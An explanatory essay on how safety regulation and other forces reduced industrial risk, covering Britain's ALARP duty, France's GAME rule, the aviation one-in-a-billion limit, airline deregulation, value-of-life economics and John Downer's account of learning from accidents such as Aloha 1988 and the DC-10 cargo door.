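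HSE's guidance to inspectors includes a case of this kind. Scaffold fans are platforms that catch falling objects before they hit people in the street, but workers may fall while putting them up. HSE says the builder should leave the fans out if the risk to those workers, even with proper precautions, would exceed the risk to passers-by. A rule requiring fans on every site would not allow that judgment.

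### How ALARP works

Unlike a fixed limit, ALARP requires companies that already meet the numerical limits to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable. The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, mine owners had to secure the roof and sides of every road that miners travelled along. According to CASCAIDr's case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable.

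The Court of Appeal said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that this was a personal-injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which now contains the general duty. The House of Lords considered the 1974 Act in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990). Lord Jauncey confirmed that the defendant has to prove that removing a risk was not reasonably practicable, and that courts should weigh the likelihood of harm against the cost of preventing it. The later law is thus clear about the burden of proof,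 but much less clear about how large a disproportion must be to count as "gross". HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on this.

The duty applies once a risk is foreseeable and there is an available way to reduce it, even if no accident has happened. In most cases inspectors compare the company's precautions with "good practice" rather than calculating anything. Good practice means the precautions HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. A company that wants to do something else must show that its alternative works at least as well. Where the law requires a company to submit a safety case (a structured argument that its plant is safe enough), HSE can reject it.

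For complex or new hazards, companies may compare costs and benefits in money. HSE multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor" to find roughly how much a company should be prepared to spend. HSE has no formula for the factor, but its nuclear specialists' rule of thumb was up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340 others, 40 of them permanently. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using 2003 values, including about £1.34 million for each death prevented, HSE calculates that eliminating the risk would be worth £9,283. Multiplying that by a factor of 10 means the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

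That is a small sum for preventing a disaster, which suggests that much of ALARP's practical effect comes from requiring good practice. HSE does not let companies use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid good practice or to justify an intolerable risk. The calculation mostly determines what a company must do beyond good practice.

Under ALARP, a company may relax its precautions if research shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people believed. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for its staff, HSE calls it a fallacy that ALARP means standards must always rise. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001, but said it did not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.

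### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. An upgrade would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 30 years.

- Reduction in the yearly chance of an accident: 1 in 20,000
- Expected deaths prevented: 1/20,000 × 100 × 30 = 0.15
- Value at £2 million per death prevented: 0.15 × £2 million = £300,000
- Most the owner might have to spend, with a disproportion factor of 10: £3 million

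If the upgrade costs £3.5 million, the owner can refuse it. The table shows what happens when circumstances change but the law and the disproportion factor stay the same.

| Situation | Cost of upgrade | Value of deaths prevented | Ceiling at a factor of 10 | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £3.5 million | £300,000 | £3 million | No |
| Engineers find a cheaper design | £2 million | £300,000 | £3 million | Yes |
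| Value per death prevented rises to £3 million | £3.5 million | £450,000 | £4.5 million | Yes |
| Cheaper design, but the plant has only 5 years left | £2 million | £50,000 | £500,000 | No |

HSE raises the value it places on preventing a death in line with national income per head, which it expected to grow by about 2 percent a year when it wrote its guidance. At that rate, after about eight years the £3.5 million upgrade would become compulsory at a similar plant with 30 years left to run, even if the upgrade got no cheaper.

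These sums leave out injuries, property damage and discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. Discounting at the effective rate of 1.5 percent a year that HSE uses for safety benefits lowers the starting value from £300,000 to about £240,000 but doesn't change any of the answers in the table. The disproportion factor makes far more difference. With a factor of 2, the starting ceiling would be £600,000 and the owner could refuse even the cheaper design.

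ALARP therefore makes more safety measures compulsory as engineering improves and wealth rises. Without the duty, even an owner who counted every death at the full £2 million would pay no more than £300,000 for the upgrade, so they still wouldn't buy it if the price fell from £3.5 million to £2 million. Under the duty, that fall makes the upgrade compulsory, so the timing depends on how soon engineers can bring the price down.

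This makes the causes of falling risk harder to separate. A researcher who looked for a change in the law before the drop in accidents would find none, and might credit the whole improvement to technology. But a fall in accidents under ALARP does not prove that the duty caused it, because some companies would have bought the cheaper equipment anyway.

The ceiling of £3 million for 0.15 expected deaths amounts to £20 million per death prevented, ten times the value used in the calculation. Someone could reasonably object that the money would save more lives elsewhere. The British government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of standard values for preventing deaths, partly to curb safety measures whose benefits don't justify their costs. HSE defends the bias on the grounds that risk estimates are imprecise and mistakes do more damage when the risk is high.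 That is a sensible reason for some margin, but it doesn't show that the margin should be tenfold.

### Duties to do everything possible

Some laws go further than ALARP and require companies to reduce risk "as far as possible". The European Commission used this wording in its 2021 draft of the AI Act for AI systems it classed as high-risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this duty is unworkable because there is always one more precaution to take.

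The evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the European Commission objected to a technical standard that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under the revised position, manufacturers had to reduce every risk without regard to cost. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put the economics in a separate document.

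Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" precautions as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. But in medical devices, "state of the art" seems to mean something close to the industry's current good practice, so a duty that sounded absolute in effect let the industry decide how much precaution was enough.

British practice suggests that the problem is ignoring cost, since a duty without a fixed end point can work if it includes a reason to stop. The duty to secure mine roofs looked absolute too, but owners had a defence if the cost was grossly disproportionate. Regulations from 2015 on major accident hazards require operators to take "all necessary measures", a phrase much like the Commission's, and HSE interprets this as a duty to reduce the risk to ALARP. Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves suggest ALARP as a compromise for AI, because it favours safety and allows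 a larger disproportion when the risk is greater.

HSE has some protection against an industry setting its own standard, because it tells inspectors that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. Equally, it doesn't make a stricter precaution compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. But HSE decides what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, trade associations and unions, so the industry still has a say. A new technology may have no good practice at all, and everyone then has to use estimates of risk when those estimates are least reliable.

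### At least as safe as before

French authorities compare the safety of new metros and tramways with that of existing ones under a rule known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or "at least equivalent overall"). France introduced the rule for urban systems in 2003. The current decree, from 2017, requires any new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, taking account of advances in accepted engineering practice, or as safe as comparable systems in light of how they have performed.

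*Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the French technical authority for guided transport and cable systems, explains how to show that a system is at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. A project's backers must prove this whenever they build a new line or modify an old one, even slightly. For projects that need authorisation, an independent body assesses their case before the state decides whether to approve it.

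They can show that the design follows recognised technical standards. If no suitable standard exists, they can compare the design with a system that has a good operating record, but they have to identify every difference between the two, including how people will operate and maintain them. STRMTG insists on looking at the whole system as well as its parts, because trains and signals that are safe separately may not be safe when used together.

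STRMTG also limits which improvements can offset which dangers. A new tramway can't have a higher risk of derailment in exchange for fewer collisions with pedestrians, because accidents that could harm many people at once need separate treatment. Its backers also can't count the benefit of getting people out of cars. STRMTG says that counting it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems.

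The clause on advances in engineering practice requires each new line to keep up with better technical standards, though an old line that nobody modifies can stay as it is. Without that clause, the rule would only stop safety from getting worse. The comparison can also mislead when serious accidents are rare, because an existing tramway may have a clean record only through luck.

The principle is hardest to apply to a truly new system. If there is no suitable system to compare it with, its backers must analyse the risks directly and show that the design meets a safety objective fixed in advance. Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the comparison was meant to avoid. France now also applies the principle to automated road transport, and STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) covers systems that carry passengers or goods.

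### New plants and old ones

Where new plants face a stricter standard than old ones, an application to build triggers the stricter standard, and the designer has to show that the plan meets it. HSE accepts such differences between old and new plants under ALARP. It notes that adding equipment later costs more, that installation can be dangerous, and that an old plant has fewer years left in which to benefit.

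Exempting old plants from a new standard slows the fall in risk. Suppose new plants are ten times as safe as old ones and companies replace 2 percent of their plants each year. After ten years, 20 percent of the plants are new and the average risk has fallen by only 18 percent. If companies add new plants without closing old ones, the average risk falls but the total rises slightly. A strict rule for new plants may slow the improvement further if it makes them so expensive to build that owners keep old plants running longer.

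### Permission to operate

A company that needs a licence can't start until it has satisfied the regulator, so doubts about safety delay it and cost it money. Where no licence is required, a company can usually carry on until someone shows that there is a problem. Behrens and Özcan describe how Britain's nuclear regulator can withhold or revoke a site's licence, after which the operator must halt, reduce the risk and submit a new safety case. Drug companies must also satisfy a regulator before they can sell a medicine, and must keep sending in data about side effects afterwards.

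The usefulness of a power to refuse depends on the standard a regulator applies, and ALARP alone may not be enough because it concerns how a company carries out an activity more than whether the activity should exist. HSE says that in rare cases a particular design is essential to a business, and inspectors could not then use ALARP to reject the design and so stop the business. They could only ask the company to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. To prohibit the activity, a government needs some other ground, such as an upper limit on tolerable risk.

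Regulators also depend on companies for much of what they know. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing airliners crashed after an automated flight-control feature responded to faulty sensor data and forced them into dives, killing more than 300 people. Behrens and Özcan report that Boeing had not shared critical information about the feature's risks with regulators or pilots. Commercial aviation already had binding standards, licences and inspections at the time of the crashes. In response, the United States tightened its aircraft licensing process and its oversight of manufacturers.

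## The case that engineering, wealth and markets came first

In response to Boeing's two crashes, the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, defended letting manufacturers do much of their own safety checking. It argued that Boeing's interests and the regulator's were almost perfectly aligned, because crashes are terrible for an aircraft maker's business.

The same idea is part of a wider explanation of why dangerous industries became safer. Engineers built better machines, which were often also safer. People grew richer and would pay more for safety. Customers avoided companies with bad records, and insurers charged those companies more. Regulators then wrote rules based on what good companies were already doing.

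In *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (1994), Cosgrove, a Boeing engineer, gives the manufacturers' view that companies improved aircraft mainly to keep the public's trust, and that fear of lawsuits mattered much less. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which was about five years ahead of its competitors when a series of crashes destroyed confidence in it. Boeing and Douglas learned from its faults and took most of the market, and Britain's aircraft industry never recovered.

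The argument is strongest where harm is sudden and easy to trace. The Cato Institute itself contrasts airliners with asbestos and tobacco, which caused illnesses that appeared years later and were hard to trace to any one company.

### Where one in a billion came from

The best example of a regulator writing down existing performance is the rule that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance, traces the number to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The reasoning went as follows:

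1. Severe accidents were happening about once per million flight-hours (10⁻⁶).
2. About 10 percent of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics or electrics. That made one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷).
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together should occur at most once per 10 million hours.
4. An aircraft was assumed to have 100 possible failures of this kind. Sharing the total equally gives each one a limit of one per billion hours (10⁻⁹).

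In a single line, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The British authority added the fourth step for convenience, having found while certifying Concorde that it was impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. A fixed share lets engineers check each failure separately. The authorities chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily", according to the European version of the guidance, which Daniels (2024) quotes in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. Britain put the one-in-a-billion limit into its general airworthiness code. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and revised its guidance in 1988.

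E. Lloyd and W. Tye explained what the limit meant in practice in *Systematic Safety* (1982), a book from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. They imagined a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 300,000 hours. At one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours, the fleet would have one about every 33 years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) reproduces their calculation in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*.

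Fleets have since grown. Ladkin counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. If they flew the same hours at the same risk, one of them would have a catastrophic system failure about every three years. The FAA has nevertheless kept the number, on the grounds that aircraft remain acceptably safe in service.

The first two steps of the derivation come straight from the accident record. The third adds a requirement, but only that new aircraft match old ones. Whether the rule requires more than that depends on the guess in the fourth step. If an aircraft has only 20 possible catastrophic failures, all at the limit, their combined rate is one per 50 million hours, five times better than the record. If it has 300, the combined rate could be three times worse.

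Newer aircraft relied on their systems for more of the functions that keep them flying, so each system had to be more reliable just to keep the total risk at the level of older aircraft. In addition to the numerical limit, the guidance forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A design that meets the limit on paper still falls short if experience shows that such a failure can happen. This is an important safeguard because such rare failures are hard to test for.

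This history supports the view that regulators followed engineers. It also shows that the rule could explain only a small part of the fall in airline deaths. If system faults caused a tenth of severe accidents, eliminating them would have cut the total by only a tenth, while the worldwide risk of death per boarding has fallen by a factor of 39 since 1968–77. The FAA says the numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

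### Jets and the plateau

Airlines began replacing propeller aircraft with jets in large numbers around 1958. Cosgrove describes a dramatic improvement in efficiency and safety, which fits the argument that safety often comes with a better product. The table shows the average yearly changes that Savage (1999) measured for large American airlines in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, with data running to 1996.

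| Decade | Passenger deaths per mile travelled | Accidents per departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −3.7% | −0.4% |
| 1960s | −14.1% | −5.6% |
| 1970s | −7.4% | −8.2% |
| 1980s | −4.3% (1980s and 1990s combined) | −2.1% |
| 1990s | | +0.8% |

Deaths per mile fell faster than accidents over the whole period for two reasons. The average trip grew from just over 500 miles to almost 1,000, while most of the danger remained in takeoff and landing. Accidents also became easier to survive. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the mid-1990s.

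Accidents per departure more or less stopped falling after 1980. Savage argues that this happened because the technology stopped changing. In 1996 American airlines still relied heavily on Boeing 727s and DC-9s, designs from the 1960s, and air traffic controllers were using equipment with vacuum tubes. A US National Research Council committee also found, in the National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, that the accident rate per departure had improved only slightly in 20 years.

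Aviation safety improved quickly when new technology arrived and stalled when it stopped arriving, as the engineering explanation predicts. But government was involved in the engineering. Savage credits the gains of the 1960s to better air traffic control as well as to jets, and the US government runs air traffic control.

The plateau also ended without another change as large as the switch to jets. In the earlier comparison of 1994–96 with 2007–15, the risk per boarding on U.S. airlines fell fifty-eightfold. That exaggerates the progress, because 1994–96 included what Savage calls a highly unusual string of five crashes that killed everyone, or almost everyone, aboard. Even so, the improvement was large. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) attributes the long-run gains to many sources, including more reliable engines, flight simulators, better weather forecasts and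 a better understanding of how pilots make mistakes. Some of these came through the market and some through regulation.

### What happened when airlines had to compete

Between 1978 and 1983, the US government stopped controlling which airlines could fly where and what they could charge, but it kept its safety rules. If competition makes companies cut corners on safety, accidents should have increased.

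Two earlier groups of economists had looked for a break in the long-term trend after 1978 and found none. Savage repeated both analyses with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion. He then extended the 1960–78 trend forward. Deaths per mile stayed close to the line until the crashes of the mid-1990s, but accidents per departure ended up well above it. A critic could say that deregulation had stalled progress, but would have to argue that it held back new technology, which Savage thinks is a stretch.

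Government oversight declined during the same years. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from four to 1.5. The agency admitted it had mostly stopped routine inspections. Savage found nothing unusual in the accident record for those years, which is some of the best evidence that airlines had their own reasons to be safe.

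He was not entirely reassured by it. An airline close to bankruptcy can operate for years with crews it trained and spare parts it bought in better times, so the effects of cutting back may appear late. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, half of the pilots said they had at least sometimes been pressured to fly with more broken equipment than the rules allowed. The union was not neutral, but pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely than others to report that deregulation had harmed safety.

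Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air. Some came from new airlines and financially troubled ones, but most came from small commuter aircraft replacing jets on quieter routes. (Commuter airlines became much safer after 1978, when they got new rules and better aircraft.) Deregulation also lowered fares by about 8.6 percent and drew people out of their cars, which he estimated prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year. On those figures, deregulation prevented many more deaths than it caused, but it prevented them on the roads, so the result doesn't show that competition made flying safer.

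Passengers have trouble rewarding a safe airline. Oster and colleagues describe later work by Savage, which found that airlines don't seem to compete on safety, because passengers can't easily see the differences and so won't pay for them. Passengers can punish a company after a crash, but they can't see the skipped maintenance that made the crash slightly more likely. Research on whether profitable airlines are safer has produced mixed results.

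### The rising price of risk

Workers in dangerous jobs usually earn extra pay, which economists use to estimate how much people value their safety. Suppose two factory jobs are the same except that, each year, one pays $100 more and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If 10,000 people work in the riskier job, the added risk will kill one of them a year on average, and together they will earn an extra $1 million. Economists would say that these workers value a statistical life at $1 million.

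Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, made this calculation for the United States at five points between 1940 and 1980. They matched census records of men's wages with death rates in each industry and allowed for differences in education, race and place. In 1990 dollars, the estimated value of a life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980. A worker who accepted an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $100 in 1940 would have wanted $400 to $500 in 1980.

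Jobs were becoming safer at the same time. If the only change had been that engineers made safety cheaper, workers would have had more of it and might have valued each further improvement less. Instead, both the amount of safety and its price rose, which Costa and Kahn take as strong evidence that demand had increased.

This finding is better evidence of falling risk tolerance than any official limit, because these workers wanted much more money to bear the same risk. The method assumes that they knew the risks and could choose between jobs.

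The timing is also evidence against crediting federal standards. Roughly 90 percent of the fall in workplace death rates between 1940 and 1980 happened before 1960. States did most of the regulating until 1960, when the Labor Department imposed federal standards on them. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. At least 82 percent of the decline came from industries becoming safer, rather than from workers moving into safer industries.

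This evidence doesn't prove that wealth was responsible. Costa and Kahn list other likely causes, including newer machinery, strong unions, higher compensation for injured workers, the decline of piece rates (which reward speed) and state regulation. Their estimate of the pay premium in 1960, when most of the improvement had already happened, is too imprecise to rule out zero.

Economists also disagree about how strongly income affects the value people place on their lives. Costa and Kahn found that a 10 percent rise in national income per head went with a rise of 15 to 17 percent in the value of life. Viscusi and Aldy, whom they cite, combined many studies and found a rise of only 5 to 6 percent. If incomes doubled, the value of life would roughly triple under the first estimate and rise by about half under the second.

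Wealth can also work through governments, since richer voters may demand stricter rules and HSE places a higher value on preventing a death as incomes grow. A study that found a strong effect of income would therefore not show how much of that effect came through the market.

### Norway's offshore criteria

From 1990, Norwegian oil companies had to write their own risk acceptance criteria, which are upper limits on risk. If an analysis shows that a platform exceeds one, the company has to act. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) challenged the common industry belief that risk analysis is meaningless without such limits. They proposed abandoning preset limits and judging safety measures by their cost-effectiveness, broadly defined, which is closer to Britain's ALARP duty.

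A preset limit may be too easy to meet. Suppose a company expects its new platform to have a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a particular disaster, and it sets its limit at 1 in 10,000. The platform passes, and nobody has a reason to ask whether a modest extra cost would bring the risk down to 1 in 50,000. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, PTIL/PSA, makes this criticism in its slides. It concludes that numerical criteria generally don't encourage companies to reduce risk, and that a weak criterion is the right choice from a business perspective.

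If most designs passed without changes, the criteria recorded what engineers were already achieving and had little effect themselves. But companies have an incentive to choose weak limits because they set the limits themselves. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) argues that the authorities should set them instead. A Norwegian report for the same regulator, Ptil, advised against replacing the limits with the ALARP principle. Its first choice was to extend the requirements in the regulations. The Norwegian criticism therefore applies more strongly to limits that companies set for themselves than to limits that governments impose.

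### What a copied rule can still do

Supporters of regulation can accept that many rules copy existing practice and still think the rules save lives, because a practice copied from the best companies is new to the worst ones. Suppose nine companies each have a yearly accident risk of 1 in a million and a tenth company has a risk of 10 in a million. If a regulator makes the tenth company match the others, the average risk falls by 47 percent.

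Ground-proximity warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into a hillside. Oster and colleagues report that these systems have nearly eliminated such accidents on aircraft that carry them. Yet Cosgrove notes that some airlines in countries that didn't require the device asked the manufacturer to remove it, and that many of the remaining accidents happened to airlines from those countries. This is hard to explain if the market alone was enough to get the technology adopted.

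Denmark similarly relies on its neighbours' practice. Offshore companies write their own acceptance criteria, but the regulator, DWEA, expects them to be no looser than those applied in comparable circumstances in other North Sea countries. The rule requires nothing new of the region's most careful operators, but it prevents a company from choosing a much weaker limit.

Copied rules can also stop companies from becoming less safe later. The pilots who were pressured to fly with broken equipment could at least point to an official list of what had to work. New airlines gave regulators another reason to keep a minimum standard. In 1991–95, according to Savage, new jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.1 for established ones. Safety rules stayed in force throughout deregulation, so the American experience shows only what competition does when airlines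 must still meet a legal minimum.

But a copied rule, like any fixed limit, has no further effect once the worst companies have caught up. Unlike better technology and richer customers, it cannot explain decades of improvement among the leaders.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The two readings predict different things about the companies furthest behind.

| What to look at | If the rule mostly recorded existing practice | If the rule made companies safer |
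|---|---|---|
| Compliance before the government proposed the rule | Almost every company already complied | Some fell well short |
| The worst performers afterwards | They continue on their earlier trend | They improve faster than similar companies outside the rule |
| Purchases of safety equipment | They rise as the price falls | They jump as the deadline approaches |
| Places with no rule, or where a government repeals it | Companies keep the precaution | Some companies drop it |
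| Designs that companies submit for approval | They pass unchanged | Engineers have to revise some of them |

The removal of ground-proximity warnings supports the second reading, at least for that device. The most useful evidence on the one-in-a-billion limit and the Norwegian criteria would be design records showing how often engineers changed an aircraft or platform because it failed the test. An aircraft or platform that passes the first time is harder to interpret, because engineers may have designed it to pass.

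Industry averages are much less useful. If the leading companies improve because of new technology while a rule forces the worst to improve, the average shows a single smooth decline, which either side can cite as evidence. To separate the two effects, researchers need figures for individual companies from before and after the rule.

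## The case that accidents and shared learning did the work

Engineers can fix a fault, and regulators can write a rule about it, only if they know it exists. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues that the aviation industry found many of the important faults by studying aircraft that had failed in service. If he is right, accidents supplied much of the knowledge behind better aircraft and stricter rules.

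Fatal crashes were common in early commercial aviation. There were 51 in 1929, about one per million miles flown (Downer, 2017, *Book Review*). Large jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Assuming an average speed of 450 miles an hour, they would have had about 35,000 fatal accidents that year at the 1929 rate. Boeing counted three, excluding an Air India crash that officials had not yet classified.

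### Downer's argument

Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, sets out most of the argument, and his academic papers supply the rest. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Critical systems on airliners fail less than once in a billion hours, judging by how rarely technical faults cause accidents.
2. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for long enough to demonstrate this before selling it.
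3. Calculations can't fill the gap, because they leave out whatever engineers have failed to imagine.
4. Most of the remaining improvement must therefore have come from investigating failures in service.
5. Investigation works this well only when many similar aircraft are flying and new designs stay close enough to old ones for the lessons to carry over.
6. Reactors are too few and too varied to meet those conditions, so people should be much more sceptical of similar claims about them.

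Downer calls tests and official oversight vital, but thinks they stop being enough well before reliability reaches one failure in a billion hours. A system that fails once in 10,000 hours has to cope with whatever normally happens in 10,000 hours. With each tenfold improvement, it has to cope with rarer combinations of weather, wear and human error. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log a billion hours.

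Manufacturers therefore have to calculate, and they rely heavily on redundancy, which means fitting backups. If two hydraulic systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as an explosion that cuts all the pipes, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that ambiguities in regulators' reasoning about redundancy lead to imperfect predictions.

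The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the remaining reliability must have come from experience. Engineers can protect an aircraft against dangers they haven't imagined. Airworthiness rules, for example, generally require its structure to withstand one and a half times the largest load expected in service, and that margin protects against some unforeseen problems. An aircraft could therefore be extremely reliable before anyone could prove it.

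The accident record also does not fully fit the argument. Savage found that American accident rates plateaued after 1980, even though airlines were flying more and had more failures to study. Downer could answer that he is explaining technical reliability, and that many accidents have other causes. That is fair, but it means his argument explains only part of the fall in airline deaths.

### What a large fleet can reveal

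Jets had flown 1.969 billion hours by the end of 2025, according to Boeing. A failure that happened once per billion hours would have happened about twice in that time, so the record is too short to confirm that any single fault meets the one-in-a-billion limit.

A large fleet flies enough hours to expose faults that are much more common than the limit allows. Ladkin puts Boeing 737 deliveries at between 11,000 and 12,000, though some of those aircraft have since been retired. If 8,000 of them each fly 3,000 hours a year, together they log 24 million hours a year. A fault shared by all of them that occurs once in 10 million hours would then appear about twice a year. In a fleet of 20 aircraft, it would appear about once in 170 years.

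Shared learning works only if the aircraft are similar. Downer (2010) says in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, despite the obvious advantages, because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminium ages and breaks. An FAA director told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a process of fifty to seventy years.

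Boeing's figures for successive generations of the 737 show how a design can improve while it changes gradually. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it too badly to be worth repairing.

| 737 generation | Hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| -100 and -200 | 103 | 1.76 |
| -300, -400 and -500 | 68 | 0.88 |
| -600 to -900 | 23 | 0.16 |
| MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

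The first three rows match what Downer would predict, but pilot training, airports and air traffic control also improved over those decades. Two losses are too few to estimate the MAX's loss rate with much confidence, but they show that a familiar airframe does not protect against a dangerous new feature. Downer says regulators could demand closer scrutiny of new designs than of "light modifications", but could never perfectly define which changes were light.

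### The cracks that testing missed

On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant fell to her death, and the pilots managed to land.

The aircraft's designers had planned for a torn fuselage. They divided the skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps between them to stop a crack from spreading. The skin was supposed to flap open around one panel and let the air out harmlessly, and the design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks.

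But Boeing's test section was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had made short flights in salty air ever since. Its skin had come unglued in places, salt water had crept in, and tiny cracks had formed around a row of rivets. The cracks joined so fast that the straps didn't stop them.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by engineers' reasonable but false belief. Such accidents tend to recur until someone finds the mistake. Two de Havilland Comets broke up within four months in 1954. The first fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out why it had broken up. After the second, they recovered the wreckage and, in Downer's account, traced the cracks to stress at the corners of the square windows.

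Aloha is a less clear-cut example than Downer suggests. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the airline's maintenance, although Downer notes that the airline disputed this and faced few if any sanctions. The board also faulted the FAA, which had required only some of the inspections Boeing had recommended for those joints. Engineers had misunderstood how quickly the cracks could link up, but they already knew the joints were a problem.

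### Why reactors are different

*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) applies the argument to the AP1000, an American reactor design. Its manufacturer, Westinghouse, estimated that each reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 2.4 million years. At that rate, 400 identical AP1000s would have one core melt about every 6,000 years on average. The world's actual reactors are of many designs, and experience with one design may be of little use in judging another.

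If normal cooling fails in the AP1000, water falls by gravity from a tank on the roof and rising air carries heat away, without the pumps that earlier designs needed. This avoids the failure at Fukushima, where a loss of power disabled emergency cooling. But it gives up a type of safety system whose weaknesses the industry had studied for decades.

According to LessWrong's *Book Review* of a history of nuclear power, the US Atomic Energy Commission had no reactor accidents to learn from in 1954, so it imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and asked designers to show that the public would still be safe.

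Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, concludes that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less easily than people believe. He may draw too sharp a contrast between aviation and nuclear power, because reactors contain thousands of ordinary valves, pumps and switches that fail often enough to study. Engineers can learn from those failures even though there are too few meltdowns to measure their rate. Downer and Ramana accept that operating experience has yielded many insights about safety systems, but insist that it cannot confirm the reliability claimed for a whole plant.

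### From a mountainside to a cockpit alarm

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Washington Monthly reports that the crash led to a rule, though investigators had recommended the remedy well before the crash.

The NTSB had repeatedly urged the FAA to require ground-proximity warning systems, but the FAA still had not acted after a Lockheed TriStar flew into the Everglades in clear weather. In 1973 the board called the device the single most effective way to prevent approach and landing accidents. The FAA replied that the system needed more work and would cost $11,000 per aircraft. At that price, equipping 2,000 airliners would have cost $22 million.

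Earlier crashes had led to a recommendation for the device, which was refused. Two weeks after the Dulles crash, the FAA adopted a rule requiring it. Airlines then had to refit aircraft already in service, but they persuaded the agency to delay the deadline by two years.

The Dulles investigation exposed another failure to share information. Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the government started a confidential reporting scheme for near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to the agency that can suspend their licences.

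### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The pressure in the hold dropped at once, the cabin floor above it gave way, and control cables snapped. Captain Bryce McCormick landed the aircraft by adjusting engine power.

Investigators quickly traced the failure to a badly designed latch. The NTSB urged the FAA to require repairs on every DC-10. The FAA reached a "gentlemen's agreement" with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which promised to modify the aircraft. The FAA could have made the repairs compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. Washington Monthly attributes the decision to fear of hurting the company financially.

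On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris without the promised changes. Its cargo door blew off and the aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. The FAA then made modifications compulsory.

Downer includes the DC-10 door failures among his epistemic accidents, but that description fits the first failure at most. By the second, in 1974, the manufacturer, the investigators and the regulator all knew what was wrong, and nobody had made sure that every aircraft received the repair.

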